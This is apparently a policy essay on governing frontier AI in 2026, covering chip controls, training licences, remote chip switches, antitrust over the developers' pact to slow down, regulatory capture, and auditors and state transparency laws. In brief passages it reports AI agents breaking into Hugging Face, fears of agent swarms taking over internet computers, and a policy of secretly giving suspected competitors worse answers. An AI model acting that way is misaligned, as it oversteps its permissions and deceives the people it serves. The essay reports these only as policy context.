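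Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* partly supports Stout, reporting that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them. But more patents do not necessarily mean enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, Epoch AI estimates that its output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The evidence so far favours Amodei on the quantity of chips.

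Amodei's argument is weaker for models than for chips. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet in December its best open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. Smuggling, renting and distillation may explain much of this, as Amodei argues. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* concludes that controls can delay a rival but no longer determine who leads in AI. Amodei could reply that a country with few chips cannot run many copies of a model, however good it is.

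He says less about the danger of the controls succeeding. If they worked perfectly, the American government would have no serious foreign rival in AI. This would be safer than Chinese dominance as long as American courts and elections kept working, but a president who escaped those checks would face no outside power able to resist. While the controls remain imperfect, each way around them gives officials a reason to ask for a more intrusive tool. Renting led to the November rule, and smuggling has led to proposals for checking customers and tracking chips.

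### Customer checks by cloud companies

Banks have to check who their customers are, and some governments want cloud companies to do the same for anyone who rents a lot of compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs these checks to enforce its existing chip controls, because it cannot otherwise know how Chinese companies are using American chips. Sastry and colleagues think a cloud provider could do most of the checking without reading the customer's data, using information it already holds, such as how many chips the customer rents and how the customer connects them.

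Checks become more powerful if a cloud company must also refuse some customers. Sastry and colleagues suggest, for example, that a developer might have to show the results of a safety audit before renting enough chips for a large deployment. They want the law to set such conditions, because a cloud company that decided for itself would have a financial reason to accept almost anyone. It might also have a reason to refuse a competitor. Google rents compute to Anthropic and trains its own frontier models, so it could learn a lot about a rival's plans if it had to inspect large customers.

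Appeals are harder here because the refusal comes from a private company. A developer that loses access to chips can sue for breach of contract, but the contract probably lets the provider obey the government. The US Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not punish someone's speech by coercing the companies that serve them. A developer relying on this ruling would have to prove that an official had coerced its provider, which could be difficult if the official made the threat by phone. Requiring providers to publish each government request would help, as would letting a refused customer go straight to a judge.

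### Licences to train

A reporting law requires a developer to tell the government about a model it trains, while a licensing law requires the developer to get permission first. Licensing could stop a dangerous model before anyone built it. It would also let officials delay a company that had criticised them, and the company might struggle to prove its model safe before the model existed. Like a ban on superintelligence, a licensing law would have to cover government laboratories too.

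Sastry and colleagues describe a way to divide the power, in which chips would not start a very large training run until several bodies, such as a regulator, independent auditors and an international agency, had each approved it with a digital signature. Some nuclear weapons have similar locks, which need more than one authorised person to open. They acknowledge that this arrangement for chips might spread power or might give too much of it to each body with a veto.

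A calculation with invented figures suggests that the voting rule decides which of these happens. Suppose there are five bodies, each with an independent 10% chance of capture by people who want to misuse it:

| Who must approve | Captors can block a harmless run | Captors can approve a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| A single body | 10% | 10% |
| All five bodies | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

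Requiring all five bodies to agree almost rules out a corrupt approval but makes corrupt obstruction four times as likely as with a single body. Letting any three decide protects against both. Madison would have recognised this reasoning and its weakness. If one president appointed all five bodies, capturing the presidency would capture them all, and the chance of either abuse would return to 10%.

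The bodies would also need to understand what they were approving, but developers guard the details of their training runs closely. Cryptographers may eventually find a way to prove that a run meets the rules without revealing anything else about it. Until then, every body with a vote could leak secrets. A licensing law could at least include a deadline, written reasons and an appeal to a judge, as emergency export orders should.

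### Controls built into chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips. The draft allows for inspections, statements by companies or, in its strictest version, signals from the chips that reveal their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called these requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has said that staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

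Officials gain little power over how a chip is used if it only reports its location, but a great deal if it can be switched off remotely. When a government orders a data centre to close, police officers have to go there, and they or a judge may object. The person who holds the key to a remote switch can act alone, so, as with an automated army, nobody else has the chance to refuse, and the owner could appeal only after the chips had stopped.

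Sastry and colleagues note that chip makers could also use the same mechanism to enforce their own terms of service. Nvidia, for example, could disable the chips of a customer that broke one of its rules. A hacker or foreign spy who stole the key could disable every customer's chips at once.

Some built-in controls avoid these dangers. The paper also discusses limiting how many chips a buyer can connect, so that nobody can assemble a machine large enough for frontier training. If the maker fixes the limit in the hardware, nobody, including officials, can tighten it later to punish someone. Such a limit is crude, though, and like a threshold it would become outdated.

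### Right-to-compute laws

Montana's governor signed the state legislature's *Right to Compute Act* on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which argues for more such laws, calls this the world's first right to compute. The act bases the right on the state constitution's protections of property and free expression. It limits government restrictions on privately owning or lawfully using computing resources to those "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict fundamental rights, and such laws often fail it.

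The act covers permits and administrative practices as well as laws, and it allows a restriction only if the government cannot achieve its aim "through less restrictive means". To license large training runs, Montana would therefore have to show why a reporting requirement was not enough. The act also lists interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping data centres from becoming a nuisance to their neighbours. An early version would have required a way to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The final version requires only that their operators write a risk management policy after the systems are running.

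But the act binds only the state and its local governments, and by its own terms it does not override federal law, so the November chip rule and the June export order would apply in Montana as they do anywhere else. It does not bind companies, so a cloud provider may still turn a customer away and a chip maker may still install a remote switch. And because the act protects only "lawful purposes", the legislature could try to get around it by making a particular use of AI illegal, or could repeal it.

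## Antitrust, regulatory capture and agreements to slow down

Right-to-compute laws limit governments but not the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. The usual legal answer to private economic power is antitrust, or competition law, which forbids companies to conspire against their customers and lets officials challenge mergers and monopolies. Antitrust became central to the AI safety debate in September 2026, because the heads of rival developers publicly agreed that their industry should slow down.

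### Three views of competition law

Robert Bork, an American legal scholar and later a judge, set out the consumer-welfare view in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), and American courts have largely followed it since. On this view, officials should act when a merger or business practice gives customers higher prices, worse products or less choice. A company does nothing wrong by being large or by ruining its rivals with a better product. Many classical liberals like this view because officials have to prove harm before they can interfere. But it can miss power that doesn't affect prices, such as when an AI developer makes a law firm drop a client but charges the firm no more than before.

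Eucken and the other ordoliberals wanted the law to keep markets open through general rules, without waiting for proof that prices had risen. Their main concern was whether new firms could still enter a market and customers could still leave a supplier. European law reflects some of this thinking. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, for example, bans certain practices by the largest online platforms, whether or not anyone can show that a particular customer was harmed.

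Progressives such as Brandeis and Khan treat size itself as political power, since a giant company can fund campaigns, employ former officials and make a town or ministry depend on it. They would therefore limit how large companies become, or which businesses they may combine. This troubles classical liberals because there is no natural point at which a large company becomes too large. Officials have to choose the limit, and they may choose one that targets companies they dislike.

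### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google sells computing power to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. According to court filings that The New York Times obtained in March 2025, Google had invested about $3 billion and owned 14% of the company, without voting rights or a board seat.

The staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, examined this partnership along with Amazon's investment in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), they found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. They warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, and harder for the developers in the deals to switch to another cloud. The deals also gave the cloud companies sensitive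 technical and business information that others might not have. The staff did not conclude that any partnership was illegal.

Britain's competition authority decided in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. After winning a monopoly case against Google over its search engine, the US Justice Department asked the judge to make Google sell its AI investments. It dropped that request in March 2025, saying that a forced sale could have unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of new investments.

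On the consumer-welfare view, Google's stake in Anthropic has probably helped customers so far, since Google's money and chips helped Anthropic become a serious rival to OpenAI and to Google. But Google may compete less hard against a company it partly owns. Suppose a price cut would bring Google $100 million in profit from new customers and cost it $95 million on its existing ones. Google would make the cut, because it would gain $5 million. But if Anthropic lost $60 million in profit as a result, Google's 14% share of that loss would be $8.4 million, and the cut would no longer be profitable. An enforcer would want evidence that this was happening, and the rapid changes at the top of the rankings in late 2026 suggest that competition is still fierce.

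An ordoliberal would favor standing rules without waiting for that evidence. These rules could forbid all cloud companies from demanding exclusivity, give developers a right to move to another cloud on fair terms, and keep a customer's technical secrets away from employees who build competing models. They would address much of what worried the FTC's staff without anyone having to decide whether Google or Anthropic had become too important.

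A progressive would be more likely to make Google choose between renting computers to AI developers and competing with them. Khan, who chaired the FTC when its staff wrote the report, had argued for such separations as a scholar. Separation would remove the conflict of interest completely, but it might also remove a source of money that few others could replace, leaving fewer developers at the frontier. It could also weaken a developer's protection against the government, because a supplier that owns 14% of a developer has more to lose if it obeys an official who tells it to cut the developer off.

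The ordoliberal rules fit the classical liberal concern best, because they protect competitors' ability to challenge dominant firms without giving officials much choice about whom to punish. But they do little about a cloud company that buys an AI developer outright.

### What could happen in a bust

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an AI bust like the ones that followed railway booms could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the American financial panic of 1893, companies that owned roughly a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised and combined many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track.

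A frontier developer that loses money depends on investors. If they lost confidence, the companies best able to buy it would be those that already rented it chips and owned part of it. American law might permit the purchase, because courts can allow an otherwise illegal merger if the company for sale is about to fail and has no buyer that would harm competition less. An official who cared only about customers might approve each sale, because the product would otherwise disappear. After three such sales, the competition that now restrains the leading developers could be gone.

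The government could rescue a failing developer instead, but it would probably want shares in return. That would give it the kind of ownership that Sanders and some Trump officials have sought even without a crisis. A rule that gave smaller buyers the first chance to bid would reduce both dangers. Legislators could more easily pass it before a crash, while no company knows whether it will be buying or being sold.

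### How an industry captures its regulator

Companies have strong reasons to influence whoever writes and enforces such rules. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry shapes its rules for its own benefit. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that capture is normal. A government can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, above all keep newcomers out, and politicians provide this service in return for votes and money. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since Congress created it in 1938.

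The public lets regulatory capture happen because the costs are spread thinly. If a rule costs each of 100 million customers $2 a year and brings each of five companies $40 million, hardly any customer will spend an afternoon fighting it, while each company can afford a large team of lobbyists.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the FTC, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why rules of this kind often have sincere supporters too. Baptists in the American South wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same law because they sold liquor illegally and had no competition while the shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law.

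Baptists would have welcomed a vigorous police campaign against Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would have opposed it because it would have ruined them. We can therefore learn more from a rule's details than from its supporters' sincerity. This matters for AI, where one executive can be both Baptist and bootlegger. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf grants that Amodei believes in the dangers he describes but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and both claims could easily be true.

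Showing that a company would profit from a rule does not show that the rule is unjustified, any more than an airline's interest in a reputation for safety discredits aircraft inspections. Better evidence would come from how the rule works:

| Evidence | If the rule is captured | If the rule is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly newcomers | Mostly the companies creating the danger |
| Less restrictive alternatives | The industry's leaders oppose them | They have failed, or experts with no stake think they would |
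| Other legal duties | The rule replaces them | The rule adds to them |
| Results | Newcomers disappear and accidents continue | Accidents fall and newcomers keep arriving |

The results are the best evidence, but they are available only after the rule has helped or caused harm, so anyone judging a proposal has to rely mostly on the first three rows.

### The call to slow down

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI models, by agreement or by law. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed" for pacing (Fortune, 2026). Around the same time, Sam Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities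 (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei wanted developers to take long enough over each model to make it safe, but he did not propose that they stop training models. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

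Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that the second step was "legally challenging" and needed government support. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver that would require officials to permit the companies' safety talks but not to join them.

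Altman said within a day that OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a blog post by Trent (2026), reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed too. The post describes the word "frontier" as working like a moat. This unusual agreement among bitter rivals could mean that the danger is obvious to everyone who sees the newest models, or that a slowdown would suit everyone already ahead.

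David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, took the second view. He told the companies to stop pretending that they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in The Patriot Post, *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and antitrust exemptions together, though he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Some members of Congress were more sympathetic, and senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). By October, the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

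Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, his policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for conspiring to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the consumers rely on the executives' public statements, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses. They argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public, and they treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

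Classical liberals should be uneasy about that last argument. A company that asks openly whether its plan is legal gives the public a chance to object, and if a court counted the question as evidence of guilt, other companies would learn to keep quiet. But the consumers have a good answer to the charge that they are attacking free speech. Their complaint is that the companies agreed to slow down without a law, and they say they do not object to AI companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency for regulation (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

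### Whether the developers need an exemption

The consumers are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements to fix prices or limit production. Nicholas Felstead argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit production. Felstead is a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk and favours safety cooperation.

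Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. An association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument in 1978 as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and that the engineers could not ask judges to decide otherwise for their own profession. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the dangers could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers. A company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

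The risk depends on how the companies arrange the slowdown. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it. Other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has several versions, and a law is a further possibility:

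| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Who controls the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Whichever developer is least cautious |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, because one model's failure halts rivals' work | The auditor |
| The developers sign a pact | High | The leading developers |
| Congress requires it | Very low, because obeying a law is no conspiracy | Congress and the agency that enforces the law |

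The features that would make a pact effective also make it easier to attack in court. Like the members of a price-fixing cartel, developers will keep to a slowdown only if they have made firm commitments, can check on one another and can punish anyone who cheats.

Daniel Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Hanley has worked for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, but part of their case is persuasive even to people who do not share that aim. If developers can already cooperate on safety, an exemption would do little except protect deals unrelated to safety. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves companies more room for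 joint safety work than the debate suggests.

This is probably right about sharing test results, warning one another of security flaws or developing common standards. Felstead (2025) worries in an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that fear of antitrust cases deters even useful cooperation of this kind, but clearer guidance could reassure the companies. The argument is weaker for a binding slowdown, which does seem to need an exemption. This makes exemptions awkward, because the cooperation that most needs one is also the kind that most resembles a cartel.

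Dean Ball suggested a smaller step in June, when he was about to join OpenAI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the FTC could publish what is in effect a no-action letter, promising not to treat companies as a cartel if they coordinated for a few specific reasons. He was sceptical about a pause but wanted it to be an option if AI began to improve itself in a sudden leap. He warned that the FTC would have to define those reasons very carefully. His example was Anthropic's policy of secretly giving suspected competitors worse answers, which the company had presented as a safeguard. If several companies agreed to do that in the name of safety, he said, it would be "wildly anti-competitive".

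Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred something close to Ball's idea. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked them in November whether an agreement to slow down needed special protection. Nearly all opposed an exemption by Congress, but many wanted guidance or prompt answers to companies that asked about a particular plan. One noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse to set anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because an agency can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

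An agency that can withdraw its promise at any time can also threaten to withdraw it, so a developer relying on the promise would have a reason to stay on good terms with the president. The letter also would not protect developers from lawsuits by state attorneys general or by consumers, such as the four who sued in September. It would not apply abroad either, and Constantin points out that the European Union abolished individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004.

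The Defense Production Act, an older American law, offers a more formal model. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials attend the meetings, and the agreements expire unless the government renews them. Both are good safeguards against a cartel. But Hegseth threatened to use another part of the act against Anthropic, so developers might reasonably wonder how voluntary an agreement under it would be.

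### Amodei's proposals for a law

By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was asking for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

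Axios reported in December that Sacks called this plan regulatory capture too. The fullest version of the charge appeared in September, before the plan was released, in a Patriot Post column by the conservative columnist Erick Erickson. He disclosed that Anthropic's own model, Claude, had written nearly all of it, which is a reason to check its facts but not to ignore its arguments. According to the column, audits cost about the same for every company, so a large one can afford them and a start-up cannot. Legal liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more, and one of the column's criticisms is that Amodei's first essay left it out.

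The November essay answered that complaint. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that a new law should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm, and that obeying it should not shield them from lawsuits. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. An industry seeking protection would normally want a single federal rule that replaced both existing liability and state laws, so by the third row of the table above, Amodei's position counts against capture.

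The argument about fixed costs is stronger when a rule covers everyone. An essay in Lawfare warns that early regulation can entrench the companies best able to comply and delay newcomers or keep them out. But according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June proposal for mandatory testing would have covered only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if their developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up below those thresholds would pay nothing. The column's example of a company that would be harmed is Meta, which, according to the column, made over $60 billion in profit last year and could pay for as many audits as Anthropic.

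A speed limit that slows only the leading developers could even help challengers, so it would be a poor way to protect the leaders. The best open model was 93 days behind the best public closed model in early December. If a waiting period delayed the leading developers by a full 90 days and everyone else kept working, the gap would fall to three days. That is the most the gap could narrow, since the leaders could keep working with their older models while they waited, and challengers that distill the leaders' models would soon have less to copy.

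The proposal would help challengers reach the frontier, but once a challenger had spent $1 billion on research, it would face the same speed limit as the leaders, which would make it harder to overtake them. In September, Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure companies that careful developers would not lose ground to careless ones, but an antitrust lawyer could read the phrase as a promise to keep the current leaders in front.

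On this evidence, the charge of regulatory capture is weak against Amodei's proposals on testing and liability but more serious against limits on speed. A fair speed limit would at least let a newcomer's first frontier model go ahead on the same terms as the leaders' first models.

### Why an agreement to slow down is the hardest case

Antitrust law discourages companies from forming a cartel, while the fear of capture is a reason to worry when they seek the government's help instead. In 1961, the Supreme Court considered a campaign by American railways for laws that would hurt long-distance lorries, and held that companies may lobby together even for laws that would damage their competitors. AI developers who might break the law by agreeing to slow down can therefore lawfully ask Congress to make them do it. Stigler expected industries to seek the government's help anyway.

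A classical liberal who takes the danger from AI seriously faces this argument:

1. One developer that slows down alone mostly gives its place to another.
2. A useful slowdown must therefore bind all the leading developers, and someone must be able to check that they comply.
3. If the developers bind themselves, they jointly control the supply of the most capable AI, as a cartel would.
4. If the government binds them, officials control how fast the frontier moves and could favour their friends or their own laboratories.
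5. So any slowdown that works concentrates power in private or public hands.

Anthropic accepts the first premise in general. In an essay that Felstead quotes, its research institute wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing public deliberation. But a short delay by a leader can still show whether others will follow, and it creates no agreement that a court could find unlawful.

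Some people would accept the third premise and let the companies go ahead. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with outside verification, because AI may advance faster than governments can act. The letter gives the developers no protection in court. It also assumes that they would choose the right pace, though they have other reasons to prefer a slow one. A slowdown that delayed $50 billion of benefits to customers would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. If it also saved the companies $4 billion on training, they would gain that money whether it reduced the chance by five percentage points or not at all. Their willingness to sign is therefore little evidence that the public should want them to slow down.

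Karpf concludes that the industry should not shape its own regulation at all. He cites Lina Khan's view that the FTC could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm under existing law. Relying on existing law would avoid both a cartel and a new licensing office, and a classical liberal should prefer it wherever it works. But the FTC mostly acts after a product has hurt people, which is too late for the kind of accident that Amodei fears.

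The form of a law matters most to the fourth premise. Amodei's proposals include two very different powers. One is a fixed-length waiting period for every developer above a published threshold, which is close to Locke's standing law. Officials would have to judge whether a new model was "much stronger" than the last, but courts could review that judgment. The other is a power to block any training run that officials consider risky, which would let them reward or punish individual developers. The waiting period will sometimes delay harmless work, but it would be much less useful to a vindictive president.

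Even a general rule could help the government and the leading developers at the public's expense. A rule that delayed the release of new models but not their use by the developer or by security agencies would lengthen the time during which only those two had the best AI. To prevent this, a slowdown would have to cover government projects and companies' internal use as well as sales to the public. It should also expire after a year or two unless Congress voted to renew it, so that its supporters would have to show what they had done with the time.

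These conditions would make a public slowdown safer than a private pact, but still not safe. The Trump administration refused the companies an antitrust exemption, yet its White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to Amodei's plan for evaluators inside every company. A government can publicly oppose a cartel and still reach an informal agreement with its members. Officials who helped set the pace would want the developers' advice about what was dangerous, and the developers would want the officials to agree that their rivals should wait.

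## Checks from outside the developers: auditors, courts, liability and federalism

Officials and developers who agree about the pace of AI have little reason to check each other, so people outside both groups, such as auditors, judges, insurers or US state governments, would have to do it. The two-sided test is a way to judge them. To pass, an institution must still do its job even when an abusive government, a dominant developer, or the two acting together want it to fail. An auditor, for example, is a poor check on any minister or developer who can dismiss them.

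### Competing private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set a required result, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every company building the cars would have to hire one regulator and follow its requirements, but could choose which one and switch later. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. A regulator that failed to achieve the required result could lose its licence.

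A government worried about biological weapons could set a date by which every frontier AI developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which would attack the developer's models to find out what criminals could make them do. A panel of experts would license only companies whose approval justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make toxins. Hadfield and Clark hope the fees would attract engineers and investors to checking AI, which governments struggle to do themselves.

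Several countries could license the same verification firms. In one example, seven firms verify facial recognition software. Three check the training data, three test the results and one uses panels of people, like juries. A country that distrusts the panels can refuse to license that firm without stopping other countries from using it. No single government could then put every verifier out of business, though it could still shut them out of its own market.

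Dean Ball's version would be voluntary for developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a public commission license private bodies to publish safety and security standards and annually audit the developers they certify. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model could no longer sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates victims of wrongful harm. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification.

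Developers might all choose the most lenient verifier. Ball answers that careful developers would have a reason to avoid a lax one, because if the commission revoked its licence after a disaster, all the developers it had certified would lose their protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. But if all the leading developers used the same verifier, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might not dare to do it.

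State legislatures have begun with weaker versions. Virginia ordered a study of independent verifiers in April 2026, and Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot scheme, according to Fathom (2026). California went further in September with SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating verifiers, but no developer has to hire one. An early version of the bill might have protected certified developers from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The final law treats an audit only as relevant evidence in a lawsuit. California has thus adopted something like Ball's verifiers without liability protection, the main incentive he proposed for developers to use them.

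A draft federal bill would require audits of large frontier developers and have the federal government license the auditors, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). OpenAI has said it would prefer a federal requirement to state ones, CIO Dive reports.

### Who licenses the verifiers and who pays them

Developers would pay the verifiers under all these proposals. Hadfield and Clark give two warnings from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to bad debt. The law shielded them from liability for their mistakes, and no government body formally supervised them. Before two 737 MAX airliners crashed, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to supervise this work.

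The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. A verifier with two equal clients loses half its income if one fails an audit and leaves, while a verifier with 1,000 equal clients would lose only 0.1%. Illinois and California bar developers from tying an auditor's fee to the result, but neither state's rule stops a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year.

A lottery could remove this pressure. Developers would pay a fixed levy into a common fund, and a public draw would assign each developer a verifier for several years. Neither the developer nor an official would choose the verifier, and the verifier would lose nothing by being strict. But verifiers would compete less, so they would have less reason to invent the better tests that Hadfield and Clark want.

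Licensing could also let an administration punish a developer by threatening its verifier's licence. Ball's rule for discouraging lax verifiers would strengthen this threat, since the verifier's other clients would lose their protection too and might urge it to give in. He tries to limit the danger by having both Congress and the president appoint members of the commission, restricting its reviews to technical competence, and denying it broad power to make rules. These limits help as long as Congress and the president disagree.

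Having several governments license verifiers would better protect developers from hostile officials. If a developer needed a certificate from a verifier licensed by any one of California, New York or Washington, officials would have to control all three governments to exclude that developer. But a dominant developer would need only one lenient government to get a certificate. The arrangement also does little when a government and a developer both want a favourable report, because the verifier depends on the government for its licence and on the developer for its income. Rival verifiers might expose a fraudulent report, as Hadfield and Clark expect, unless they hoped to win the same client.

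### State laws on transparency and audits

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 rely mainly on making developers publish their plans. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and impose their heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their other terms differ:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
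|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and send state officials confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. These summaries matter because Ball expects developers to make more of their most important decisions before releasing a model.

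The developer writes most of its own standards, and the state punishes it for breaking them. This suits classical liberals who dislike licences, since nobody needs permission to train a model. But a developer can make compliance easy by promising little. The fines are also small, since $1 million is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate of $65 billion a year. The laws will therefore work mostly through publicity, by giving journalists, customers and victims' lawyers a written promise to compare with what the developer did.

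The developer also controls much of what outsiders see. In Illinois, it removes trade secrets and security details from the audit report before sending it to the state, and DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. A bill in the New York State Assembly (2026) would let the attorney general read the whole report. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary, and from 2029 developers could hire only verifiers accredited by the state. The bill was in committee after its introduction in July.

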